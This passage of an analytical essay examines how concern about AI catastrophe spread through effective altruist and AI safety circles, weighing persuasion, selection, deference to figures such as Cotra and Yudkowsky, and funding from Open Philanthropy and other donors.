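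Other students encountered the argument before university. In 2022 the Atlas Fellowship chose 100 teenagers from more than 4,000 applicants, brought them to Berkeley for 12 days and offered scholarships of up to $50,000. Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund funded the program. Evan Osgood, now at Penn, heard alignment researchers speak there and became convinced that the problem was serious. He now does research on AI security.

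Samuel Ratnam, another Atlas fellow, says that a different programme for school students left him "AI safety-pilled". He says its worksheets feel as though they "indoctrinate you into an ideology", and he later returned to help convert others. He can also defend his view. He points to software agents that already run commands on people's computers, and argues that once AI trains its own successors, any flaw in its goals will compound. A student could have learned this reasoning from the worksheets or worked it out since, and only their answer to an objection they hadn't met before would help to show which.

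Two people in the article heard the case and then distanced themselves from the community. Crystal Lin, a former co-president of the effective altruism club at the University of Toronto, found the ideas interesting but quit because "I didn't enjoy how instrumental I felt". A woman whom the magazine calls Alice attended the Atlas Fellowship, where three men challenged her feminism. On the last night, an instructor drew her into an argument that left her in tears, about whether biology explained why men were more successful in rational pursuits. Alice, who restricted her contact with the community after that, thinks AI frightens rich white men because they have nothing else to fear.

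In the magazine's quotations, neither woman says she found a mistake in the argument about AI. They left because of how people treated them. A programme that loses its doubters this way becomes more uniform without persuading anyone. If Alice had stayed, the others would have had a determined critic to answer.

### What recruits say brought them in

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) reports a 2023 Open Philanthropy survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked for the four biggest influences on their careers, 25% named a university group, the most common answer, while 20% named 80,000 Hours and 11% named Yudkowsky's writing. Bergal warns that her team found some respondents through the organisations it was evaluating, and that people may have thought first of projects Open Philanthropy funded because it was running the survey.

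This influence was concentrated in a few groups. In the earlier *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021), respondents named 66 local groups, but those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 44% to 53% of the credit, depending on how Rose weighted the answers. Those four groups were older than many of the others, which partly explains their lead. If their members also shared friends and reading lists, a head count would overstate how many independent opinions they held.

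These surveys ask about careers, so they can't show where anyone's beliefs came from. Three people whose stories Bergal collected might all credit a university group with their careers, but only Catherine Brewer describes one as the source of her interest. Bergal says her selection of stories was partly cherry-picked. Brewer, who makes grants for AI governance, became interested by arguing with friends at Oxford. Max Nadeau, who now makes grants for technical safety research, already thought at school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that people needed to make sure it went well. Harvard's AI safety community introduced him to others working on the problem. Adam Kaufman, a safety researcher, had long thought superintelligence would be frightening but far off, and grew more worried as language models improved. He also says that being around smart people who planned to work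 on AI safety was probably necessary for him to consider it seriously.

The surveys also leave out everyone who heard the argument and did something else. A survey of priests would find that many had gone to Sunday school, but it wouldn't show how many other children had gone and lost interest.

### Persuaded, selected or paid

Persuasion, selection and pay would all leave a campus group full of worried students. Suppose 100 students join a reading group and 30 of them are already worried about AI. If 60 of the other 70 drop out, three-quarters of the remaining students will be worried, even though nobody has changed their mind.

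Selection can't be the full explanation, because people change their views after they join. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, 42% of effective altruists had switched to a different cause since joining, and 54% of the switchers, or about 23% of everyone surveyed, had moved towards reducing catastrophic risks and protecting the long-term future. But the figures don't separate people who found the arguments convincing from people who, like the Columbia president, yielded to the people around them.

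The evidence that people agreed because of money is weaker, and it concerns what they say more than what they believe. The student whose experience was much like the Columbia president's was sure that lying about prioritising AI safety would bring funding, but refused to do it. Anyone who did lie for funding would have added to the number of apparent believers without becoming one. Comparing organisers' anonymous estimates of the risk with the views in their grant applications would show how often this happened.

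The groups could easily collect most of the other missing data by asking every student to estimate the risk before the first session and again a year later, including students who had left. If those who stayed had been worried from the start, the group mainly selected worried students rather than making them worried. If their estimates rose well above those of leavers who had begun with similar views, something in the group probably changed their minds.

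For the very selective programmes, the applicants they narrowly turned down are an even better source of evidence. Those who just missed a place at Atlas were probably much like those who just got one, so comparing how worried the two groups are now about AI would work almost as well as assigning places by lottery. A large difference would not show whether the lectures or the company of other participants had caused it.

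Students who heard the argument and rejected it could help separate those two causes. An interviewer from outside the movement should question them, because people who leave a club often give whatever answer will end the conversation. If most can state the argument accurately and name the step they reject, the groups are losing people who thought about it, and the agreement of those who remain deserves less weight. If most left because they were bored, busy or insulted, their departure is weak evidence about whether the argument is sound.

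## Whom insiders defer to: the 2022 survey on AI timelines

In October 2022 Sam Clarke, of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, asked people who work on AI risk whose judgement they rely on about AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach some level, such as human-level ability. His survey is the closest thing to a direct measurement of copying in these communities. People in them can often name the friend or the essay that brought them in, but that doesn't show whose judgement they rely on now. The survey covers only timelines, and Clarke didn't ask whether anyone thought AI was dangerous.

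### The same ten people

Clarke explained his worry in the post that advertised the survey, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*. He suspected that few of the people who quoted a date had worked it out themselves, and he seldom heard them say where they got it. Listeners would then treat each date as an independent opinion, when everything the community knew might come from "the same (e.g.) ten people". They would overestimate the evidence and become too confident. People who mostly talked to each other might also settle on similar dates for no good reason.

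He didn't object to deference itself, meaning knowingly adopting the judgement of someone who seems better placed to judge. Most people have no time to forecast AI. He only asked them to say when they were deferring, for instance by explaining that they had taken Ajeya Cotra's date because she seemed to have thought about it most.

One commenter ran into the problem in 2018, when more than a dozen people said that AI was about to pass a certain threshold. Asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were saying it. The commenter spoke to a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The dozen had added almost nothing to Hassabis's opinion, but about a year later he turned out to be right.

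### Whom the 91 named

Anyone could take the survey, and 91 users of LessWrong and the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, did. Clarke asked whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on timelines. Respondents who relied on their own impression could name themselves.

"Myself" and Cotra received the most mentions, each at least twice as many as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Holden Karnofsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano came next, each with roughly twice as many mentions as anyone below them. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order a little but not the overall pattern.

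Clarke and his collaborator McCaffary also grouped people whose views rested on similar assumptions. They put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's forecasting report into an Open Philanthropy cluster, Yudkowsky and MIRI into a second cluster, and Kokotajlo into a category of his own. In *AI timelines deference*, McCaffary calls the first two clusters influential but ideologically different.

Respondents named themselves about as often as they named the most trusted forecaster, which counts against the idea that the whole community copies a guru. But Clarke warned that the line between deferring and having one's own impression is vague, and respondents may have drawn it in different places. Having an "inside view", a judgement based on one's own understanding, also carries prestige on these forums. One commenter suggested that the survey really showed whom people claim to defer to.

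A LessWrong user who had probably ticked "inside view" described their view as a mixture of confusion, strong intuitions and beliefs picked up from "hanging around a group of people". Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had "trickled down" to this person, who would have given both forecasts less weight if seeing them for the first time. The person was copying others, by their own description, but the survey would have counted their answer as independent thought.

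The respondents were also self-selected. They took part after reading a post about deference, and Clarke and McCaffary doubted that they represented even forum users. The survey recorded whom respondents deferred to but not why, so its results don't distinguish someone who had studied Cotra's model from someone who had only heard her forecast.

### Forty dates from fifteen people

Suppose 40 people each state a date, and their sources follow the survey's minimum ratios. Leaving out the less popular names, 10 people worked the date out for themselves, 10 took it from Cotra, and 5 took it from each of Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky. The 40 dates then come from 15 people.

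If those 15 make independent errors of about the same size, the simple average of the 40 dates is worth even less than 15 opinions, because Cotra's error enters it ten times. The effective number of independent opinions is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

1 / (0.25² + 4 × 0.125² + 10 × 0.025²) ≈ 7.6

If Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano are treated as a single source, as the clusters suggest, that source accounts for half of the 40 dates, and the effective number of sources falls to about 3.5. If five of the ten people who relied on themselves had in fact absorbed that source's date, it falls to about 2.4.

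Respondents could name three people and may have blended their views, so the real figures would differ. The example still shows why Clarke's advice is worth following. If all 40 people said where their dates came from, a listener could count each source once and get the benefit of 15 opinions instead of 7.6.

### The date that people borrowed

Cotra's forecast, known as Bio Anchors, started from several guesses at how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the world. Most were based on biological quantities, such as the amount of computation a human brain performs. She then estimated how quickly the computation available to AI developers would grow, counting better algorithms as extra computation. These estimates produced her date of about 2050.

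Cotra's forecast now looks about twenty years too late, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). She got the growth in spending and the fall in chip prices nearly right, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. She had relied mainly on one paper about image recognition and acknowledged that she had spent less time on this part than on any other.

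Cotra's figures imply that effective computation would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew about 10.7-fold. At constant rates, a trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the slower pace and 12 at the faster one. Everyone who adopted Cotra's date also adopted this error, and so expected powerful AI later than they should have. Deference in this case spread reassurance rather than the alarm that critics usually attribute to contagion.

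Cotra's reasoning was public, so other people could check it for errors. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that her estimate of algorithmic progress had little support. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Clarke's post was surprised that people took the forecast so seriously, because its methods would have greatly overestimated the computation needed for machine vision and language. Kokotajlo went through Cotra's spreadsheet, changed the numbers he disagreed with and got a median of about 2030. His date isn't fully independent of hers, since a flaw in the model's structure would affect both, but it is much better evidence than a repetition of her date would be.

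In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky asks why anyone should trust a model that gives 2030 or 2050 depending on the settings, and suggests that people start from an intuition and then look for numbers to match. Kokotajlo replied that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe.

Yudkowsky's main charge is that Open Philanthropy let Cotra's late date, and a colleague's estimate of about 5% for AI catastrophe, guide its funding. People with inside knowledge of the foundation replied that many of its staff had expected AI sooner, rated the danger higher, and made grants on that basis. If they are right, it is an overstatement to treat the Open Philanthropy cluster as having one opinion. Yudkowsky also complains that people trade timelines "as if they were astrological signs".

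### When and whether

The survey can't show how many people copied their concern about AI catastrophe, because someone can adopt another person's timeline without adopting their fear, or vice versa. Clarke suspected that deference was also a problem in conversations about p(doom), a person's probability that AI ends in catastrophe, but he didn't collect data on this.

A few people have admitted to deferring to others. A commenter on his post had read Yudkowsky's essays in 2014 and 2015 and thought the argument about unfriendly AI made sense, but was "mostly deferring to Eliezer on it" because he was so much smarter. The commenter's belief evidently came from both the argument and trust in its author.

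Clarke's definition would miss some cases like this. He said that people who adopt a conclusion because they find the argument persuasive aren't deferring. Another commenter objected that people can give technical reasons for a belief they took on trust. If a clever friend says that AI is ten years away because of some detail about training, the listener may believe the date because the friend is clever, but remember the detail as the reason. The friend may also have left out the counterarguments, or never have heard them.

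### More people looking on one side

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster in the group Samotsvety, applied this worry to the whole debate in early 2023. He argued that a small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments that AI would cause a catastrophe, and that no comparable community had spent as long looking for arguments that it wouldn't.

People who find the case for AI risk absurd when they first hear it usually move on, while those who find it plausible may build a career on it. As one of Sempere's colleagues put it, the skeptics who leave probably have weak objections that the worried side can answer. But if those skeptics had spent years improving their objections, they might have had a much stronger case. The same imbalance exists in theology, where far more people work full-time on defending Christianity than on refuting it.

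Suppose there are 20 good arguments to find on each side, and the worried side has found 15 while the skeptics have found 3. A fair-minded newcomer who reads all 18 will think the worried side has a much stronger case, although the full set is evenly balanced. This can happen without anyone copying or silencing anyone, so recruits could all think independently and still be wrong in the same direction.

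A commenter on the post accepted some of the imbalance but thought it mattered less than Sempere believed, because extra effort makes much less difference to finding the thousandth argument than the tenth. After two decades of debate, the commenter thought, few large considerations could remain undiscovered, and anyone could read the existing ones. In the example, the gap would close as both sides approached 20. This answer works well for simple objections but less well for those that need years of technical work, because hardly anyone has had a reason to do that work.

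The same reply argued that social pressure outside these communities pushes people the other way, since the idea of machines killing everyone sounds like science fiction. The writer had needed time and discussions with friends to take the idea seriously. A critic could call that contagion, but people usually come to terms with strange, true ideas in the same way.

Sempere said he was partly arguing against his own imperfect understanding of views he had met between 2016 and 2019, which perhaps nobody still held. He worried that he was rationalising a gut feeling, and that he might have made himself unable to learn from other people's arguments. He still put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2070 at around 10%, and was arguing against estimates of 70% or 80% and above, such as the 96% given by someone he had met at a social event. His argument is a reason to distrust that sort of confidence,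 but he didn't think it removed the case for concern.

A staff member at 80,000 Hours described already making this kind of correction. They found the arguments of worried experts persuasive but lowered their estimate to near 5% because of doubts like Sempere's. They called this deferring "at a discount" and noticed that it could tempt the experts to exaggerate to compensate. Another commenter suspected that 5% had become a polite way of saying "can't rule it out", since hardly anyone ever said 0.1%; if so, some of the agreement around 5% does not reflect actual estimates.

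### Agreement as a qualification

Carla Zoe Cremer had described why such corrections might be rare in effective altruism. In *Objections to value alignment between effective altruists*, based on her experience of the movement from 2015 to 2020, she criticised its preference for "value-aligned" people. Nobody had clearly defined the term, but she took it to mean agreeing with the movement's main values, methods and priorities. Such people work together efficiently but are also likely to share blind spots.

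Cremer thought a reverence for intelligence made this worse. Members deferred openly to a few leaders because they considered them cleverer and thought deferring was humble. Anyone puzzled by a leader's decision risked looking slow if they questioned it.

She also described how deference could push up estimates of catastrophe. Members think it reasonable to give some weight to the views of their intellectual peers, and they count other members as peers. In a hypothetical group where nine members put a risk at 2% and the tenth puts it at 80%, the average is 9.8%. Adding 90 equally competent outsiders who also say 2% would lower the average to 2.8%, so the result depends heavily on whom a forecaster counts as a peer. One commenter defended the practice, arguing that effective altruists are often the experts on extreme risks because they have studied them most. This defense is less convincing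 because no one can yet score their forecasts.

Cremer relied mostly on her own observations and said there was little data on how similarly members think. She did cite surveys in which 64% to 81% of effective altruists favoured consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine what is right, compared with 23% of philosophers. But a movement devoted to doing the most good will attract consequentialists, so the difference could easily come from who joins.

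Some of the replies supported her. One commenter agreed that members deferred to leaders without checking whether they deserved it. Another had heard people say they trusted long unpublished documents on AI that supposedly existed inside OpenAI and MIRI. That is closer to an information cascade than anything on the public forums, because people could see what the insiders had concluded but not why. A third thought that the people closest to the research were more skeptical, and that deference was much more common among those on the edge of the movement. If so, counting everyone who worries about AI would exaggerate the number of independent opinions much more than counting only researchers would.

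In early 2023 about ten effective altruists published a longer critique called *Doing EA Better*. They said they had each reached most of its criticisms independently. They stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers and funding, and they thought many others kept quiet for the same reason. *Doing EA Better* argued that the movement welcomed "shallow" criticism, such as a correction to a calculation, but resisted "deep" criticism of its leaders or basic assumptions. It pointed to a pseudonymous entry in a criticism contest that had warned about conflicts of interest in taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried. The entry won no prize, and Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed soon afterwards.

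They mostly infer their claims about funding from who received grants. The voting system on the EA Forum is easier to check. Established users' votes can count for up to 16 times as much as a newcomer's, and the site hides comments whose score falls too low. Two senior users can therefore outvote 13 people who liked a comment. They may use this power only against bad comments, but it lets a few people influence which arguments everyone else reads. This is a second source of the imbalance Sempere describes, because even skeptics who stay and write may not reach many readers.

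### From 5% to 95%

Deference has not brought the movement's leaders to a single opinion. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, asked attendees for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. The 59 who allowed publication gave answers from 5% to 95%. The median was 25%, the middle half lay between 14% and 50%, and nine people said 70% or more.

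These respondents can't all have copied the same number. Some of the spread comes from how they read the question. One didn't count disempowerment if human preferences still shaped the future, and another put extinction alone below 10%. But their readings would have to differ greatly to explain answers as far apart as 5% and 95%.

The 59 respondents could disagree widely without having thought independently. If 20 of them had taken 10% from one leader, 20 had taken 25% from another and 19 had taken 80% from a third, their answers would range widely but reflect only three opinions. Respondents may also have copied the belief that the danger is serious and then disagreed about its size. Nobody answered below 5%, but selection alone could explain that, because people who think the risk is negligible don't usually lead organisations devoted to it.

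The attendees agreed much more on timing. They gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Half of their answers fell between 2031 and 2036, a far narrower range than AI researchers in general have given for similar milestones. One commenter complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their views and given them memos by the community's central figures. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos.

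People who have seen the same evidence can also name similar years without copying each other, and they may be very unsure of those years. *Broad timelines* (2026), an essay by Toby Ord, points out that Kokotajlo, who is famous for expecting AI soon, gives an 80% range from 2027 to after 2050. That range is much wider than the spread of the leaders' central dates.

The organisers could find out how much of the agreement comes from deference by asking each person for two dates, one based on their own reasoning and one that takes other people's views into account. A commenter on Ord's essay already distinguishes between the two, and usually reports something close to the first "to avoid deference cascades". The commenter gave AI an even chance of fully automating AI research within five years, and said that deferring to others would make the estimate slightly later. They added that the two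 were hard to separate completely because their own view came from talking to so many people.

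## Claims that a few donors manufactured the concern

Nuño Sempere worried that far more people had looked for arguments that AI would cause a catastrophe than for arguments that it wouldn't. Money could explain that imbalance. Since 2023, reporters, researchers and officials have gone further and accused a few donors of manufacturing the concern.

Donors manufactured the concern only if their money led people to believe in the risk. Funding can also affect whose views are heard, or let people who were already worried work on the problem full-time.

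### The fellows in Washington

Brendan Bordelon reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, October 2023) that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that he wrote Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" in 2022. The three senators leading work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. The arrangement is legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay the salaries of such fellows (Fortune, 2023).

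Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that it didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and that its fellows disagreed about them. But an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said that the fellowship would consider people who shared the foundation's "interests in global catastrophic risks". It also promised ideological diversity and said that candidates needn't hold any particular worldview. People can be interested in a risk without thinking it is large, but those who consider AI catastrophe absurd are unlikely to apply. Interest in the risk therefore seems to have influenced who became a fellow, before any of them were paid.

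The money may also have influenced lawmakers indirectly. In September 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the think tank RAND, testified to a Senate panel about existential risks from AI. Senator Mitt Romney said that the testimony of Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Open Philanthropy had given RAND $5.5 million for work on AI risk that April. Alstott was already circulating a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI that month, so the grant is unlikely to have given him his views. RAND says that its funders can't influence its conclusions. Even if that is true, the grant supported a place where Alstott could work on AI risk and speak with RAND's authority.

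In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a later Politico report, an anonymous researcher more directly accused the money of creating belief, saying that policymakers were coming to accept existential risk because the message was "constantly in your face". That would be copying, since repetition isn't a reason to believe something. But the researcher didn't name anyone who had changed their mind this way, and some of the intended audience resisted. Just after a campaigner lobbied him at a screening of a film about AI and nuclear war, Representative Ted Lieu said he wasn't sure that AI posed such threats.

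The researcher asked for anonymity to avoid losing funding, which is better evidence that the money keeps doubters quiet than that it manufactured the concern. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, similarly said that many people in technology disagreed with the warnings but lacked the "funding or organizations to make a counter-position". Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, answered that experts really do disagree and that the foundation had "no desire to paper over it". The foundation's essay contest that year had rewarded skeptics, but prizes don't give them an institute or jobs in Senate offices.

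Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, said that her superiors at Johns Hopkins University's Center for Health Security had pressed staff to present problems as catastrophic in order to win more money from Open Philanthropy. The centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats "long predated" the foundation's first grant in 2016. Researchers could check whether the grants changed what the centre said by comparing its publications from before and after that date, and could do the same for think tanks that took money to study AI.

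Technology companies, like donors worried about AI, helped pay for congressional staff. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023), published two months after Bordelon's first report, described six AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had placed in the Senate. A former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI had proposed the programme, and Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of its funding. Two of the three senators working with Schumer now had fellows from both AAAS and Horizon, and Horizon had given the AAAS programme $150,000.

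### What the billion dollars paid for

Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map of the "AI existential risk ecosystem" lists hundreds of organisations, and she traces much of their money to a few donors. She adds Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, to the three she named in Freethink. By her count, they have put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI, with Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest donor. She concludes that the movement is "top down" rather than grassroots.

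David Sacks drew on Weiss-Blatt's research in November 2025, when he accused a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of manufacturing the American public's distrust of AI. Eva Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that he called the funding "propaganda money". Sacks treated all of the funding as publicity spending, but Weiss-Blatt's billion-dollar total includes money for studying the risk and for research on making AI systems safe.

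The two Politico reports on Open Philanthropy's network give the sizes of several grants. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives the size of another.

| Recipient | Amount | Date | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $97 million | Before its 2019 launch, and 2021 | Policy research |
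| OpenAI | $30 million | 2017 | AI safety work |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $16.5 million | From 2016 | Technical research |
| RAND | $15.5 million | 2023 | AI risk ($5.5 million) and biosecurity ($10 million) |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | 2022 | Research and public statements |
| MIRI | $3.75 million | 2017 | General support, mainly for research |
| Horizon | About $3 million | 2022 | Policy fellowships |

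These grants add up to about $171 million. About two-thirds went to organisations that study policy or supply staff to policymakers, and a little under a third to technical work. The split probably isn't typical, because Politico was looking for money that reached Washington. Little of the funding fits the word "propaganda". CSET, which received more than half, says it has complete control over its research and that some of its researchers emphasise AI's current harms. The Center for AI Safety is a better example for Sacks, since it organised the 2023 statement on extinction within months of its grant, though the money helped it collect signatures from people who were willing to sign.

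A total of $1 billion is believable, since Open Philanthropy spent over $400 million on AI safety in 2025 alone. But the total depends on what is counted. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict regulation of AI, received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021. A total based on spending rather than gifts would include only the part of that sum the institute had used. Money that passes from one organisation to another can also be counted twice. For example, Horizon's $150,000 for the science association's fellows would count as income for both organisations.

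The AI industry spends far more. Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026) reports that Microsoft has committed about $145 billion to capital spending this year, mostly on AI infrastructure. At that rate, Microsoft spends the equivalent of Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion every two and a half days. Lobbying is a fairer comparison, because building data centres doesn't persuade voters. According to figures from the political-spending tracker OpenSecrets, cited in a news report that Espiritdescali reposted on a discussion forum, Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft each spent more than $10 million on lobbying in 2023. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm spent $80,000, less than a five-hundredth of the four companies' total.

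That ratio exaggerates the difference, because the companies also lobby on taxes and competition law, and the definition of lobbying excludes most of what the donors pay for, such as grants to CSET and the salaries of Horizon fellows. Hanson was talking about AI policy fellows and staff when he called the money "overwhelmingly lopsided" in favour of the worried side, and he could be right even though the industry is far richer. The companies have since found other ways to reach the same people. Sludge describes a group founded in December 2024 that takes congressional staff on trips where they hear about AI policy. Of its 15 advisers, 12 are current or recent corporate lobbyists.

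Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the donors had changed public opinion. In it, 83% of people in China thought AI would do more good than harm, compared with 39% in the United States. But the two countries differ in many ways besides Moskovitz's grants. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a newsletter about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than extinction. So if the donors were trying to buy public opinion, they did not make extinction the public's main fear.

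Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks of a technology that could also bring enormous benefits, and that leaders across the political spectrum share its concern. Adelstein added that rich people's agreement that a risk is serious isn't an argument against it. Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows how much of the visible agreement would exist without the grants.

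### Karnofsky before the money

Open Philanthropy supplied most of the money, so it matters how its leaders came to be worried. One of them, Holden Karnofsky, left an unusually full record of how he did. In 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, people who would later call themselves effective altruists told him about Yudkowsky's ideas. He found them fascinating, but almost nobody with relevant expertise endorsed them, so he assumed that experts had strong counterarguments.

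He never dismissed the danger altogether. In a 2010 post on GiveWell's blog, he said that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he didn't think the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, was a good place for a donor's money. The following year he argued the matter with Jaan Tallinn in an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published. Tallinn, one of the donors whom critics now blame for the concern, failed to win over the man who would later run the largest fund.

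The Singularity Institute hoped to prevent disaster by working out how to give a superintelligent machine goals compatible with human values. In May 2012, Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* argued that switching on such a machine would carry a more than 90% chance of catastrophe, even if 100 of the world's ablest people had checked the design. He argued that one small mistake in the machine's goals or its picture of the world would be enough, and that nobody could test the theory first.

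His other objection was that AI might not need goals at all. Google Maps compares routes and shows the best one, and a person decides whether to follow it. Karnofsky called such a system a "tool", as opposed to an "agent" that acts on its own conclusions, and thought advanced AI could work the same way. It seemed to him that the Institute had ignored this possibility. He concluded that withholding money from it would probably do more for its mission than donating.

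Karnofsky thus criticised one organisation and its plan more than he criticised concern about AI catastrophe. In his first objection, he was even more pessimistic than the Institute, because he doubted its solution would work.

By early 2015 Karnofsky thought the problem was real. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he gives most weight to finding that experts didn't seem to have counterarguments. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, friends in machine learning told him that their colleagues mostly weren't interested in the question and had no concrete reasons for dismissing it. When Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. Instead Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a problem. The criticisms Karnofsky read were weak, and no researcher he came across used his distinction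 between tools and agents. Reports from a conference in Puerto Rico early in 2015 reinforced his impression. He also learned more about reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, and came to think that agents might be easier to build than tools.

This is fairly good evidence that he responded to reasons, since he made a prediction that turned out wrong and changed his mind accordingly. But his evidence was largely how other people had reacted, and some of it came through friends. He says a changing social circle was a factor, "though a relatively minor one". It is hard for anyone to judge their own case, because the same friends could have supplied the evidence and made it more comfortable to accept. One of his housemates was Nick Beckstead, who had helped found the Centre for Effective Altruism.

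Karnofsky also resolved to put more weight on arguments that were getting serious attention from the relevant people in effective altruism, because he thought they had been right about AI before he was. This open deference made his later judgements less independent.

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explains that Open Philanthropy deliberately gave individual leaders' views major weight, and that his change of mind was a major factor in its decision to fund work on AI. Many of the organisations on Weiss-Blatt's map owe their money partly to that one judgement. An outsider who treats each of them as a separate opinion that AI is dangerous would be counting Karnofsky's opinion many times.

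### The grant to OpenAI

The best-documented tie between friendship and money is Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI. The foundation disclosed in its announcement that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The grant gave Open Philanthropy a seat on OpenAI's board for a few years. The foundation said it was paying for safety work, not buying a stake in the company.

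Relationships like these are a good reason to ask whether Open Philanthropy would have picked OpenAI if its leaders had lived elsewhere, but they are much weaker evidence that the money made anyone worried about AI. Karnofsky had changed his mind roughly two years before the grant, and he published his account the year before it.

Other grants and jobs stayed within a similarly small circle. Beckstead investigated the 2017 grant to MIRI, which his housemate had declined to recommend five years earlier. Luke Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute in 2012 and commented on a draft of Karnofsky's critique. By 2023 he led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and sat on Anthropic's board. Coefficient Giving records that Karnofsky left the foundation in April 2024, and he now helps design Anthropic's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. If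 these people share a mistaken assumption, they might carry it from the charity to the funder and then to the company without meeting anyone paid to question it.

Open Philanthropy's rules list a spouse who is an executive at a grantee as an example of a conflict of interest, and they require extra disclosure and review from the staff who investigate grants. But from August 2017 the foundation disclosed these relationships only internally by default. The OpenAI grant came a few months before the change, which is partly why outsiders know so much about the grant.

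### Shares in Anthropic and jobs in newsrooms

By 2026 critics had turned to Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic. In a post on X that September, Bass (2026) claimed that the stock, now held by Moskovitz's foundation Good Ventures, had risen in value from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. Bass argues that this creates a loop in which Anthropic's growth gives the foundation more money for groups that warn about AI, and their warnings make Anthropic's models seem more powerful and lead to regulation that suits the company. On this account, METR, which evaluates AI models, can't judge Anthropic independently because METR's funders depend on Anthropic's success.

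Moskovitz had told Politico in 2023 that any returns from the investment would go back into philanthropy. That answers the suspicion that he funds warnings to enrich himself. It does less to answer Bass, since it ties the money available for grants to the value of one AI company. But Bass also predicts that organisations in the network can't afford to hurt Anthropic, and at least one of them has tried to. In November 2026, just before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety signed a statement accusing the company of racing to build the technology it warns about. The Center announced its signature in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

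Bass also accuses the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which funds fellowships that place reporters in newsrooms, of publishing "AI Doom" articles in *Time*, *The Verge*, *Science* and elsewhere. Three days later, Crozier (2026) reported in the *Washington Examiner* article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about possible harms from AI.

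Tarbell's defence is that its funders have no say in what the reporters write. Even if that is true, a donor who pays for reporters on one subject still influences how much coverage it gets, and whoever awards the fellowships influences which reporters provide it. Comparing the fellows' articles with those of unfunded colleagues on the same desk would show whether the fellows are more alarmed. Comparing what the fellows wrote before and after their fellowships would help show whether the programme made them so.

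Newspapers also had a commercial reason, independent of any foundation, to print alarming stories. Weiss-Blatt herself supplies some of the evidence. In 2023 a writer at the *Guardian* said that its article on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as the one on best cases. An essay about "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website on the day it appeared.

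### Belief and money in order

Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt essay *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* contains the best evidence about timing, though she uses it to argue that the movement advertised itself with malaria nets while its leaders cared most about existential risk. In 2011, a prominent member said the group that became 80,000 Hours should talk about "lives saved" in public and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk". William MacAskill wrote in 2012 that people who joined because of global poverty often found the arguments about existential risk convincing. In 2013, Yudkowsky called existential risk "the actual plot".

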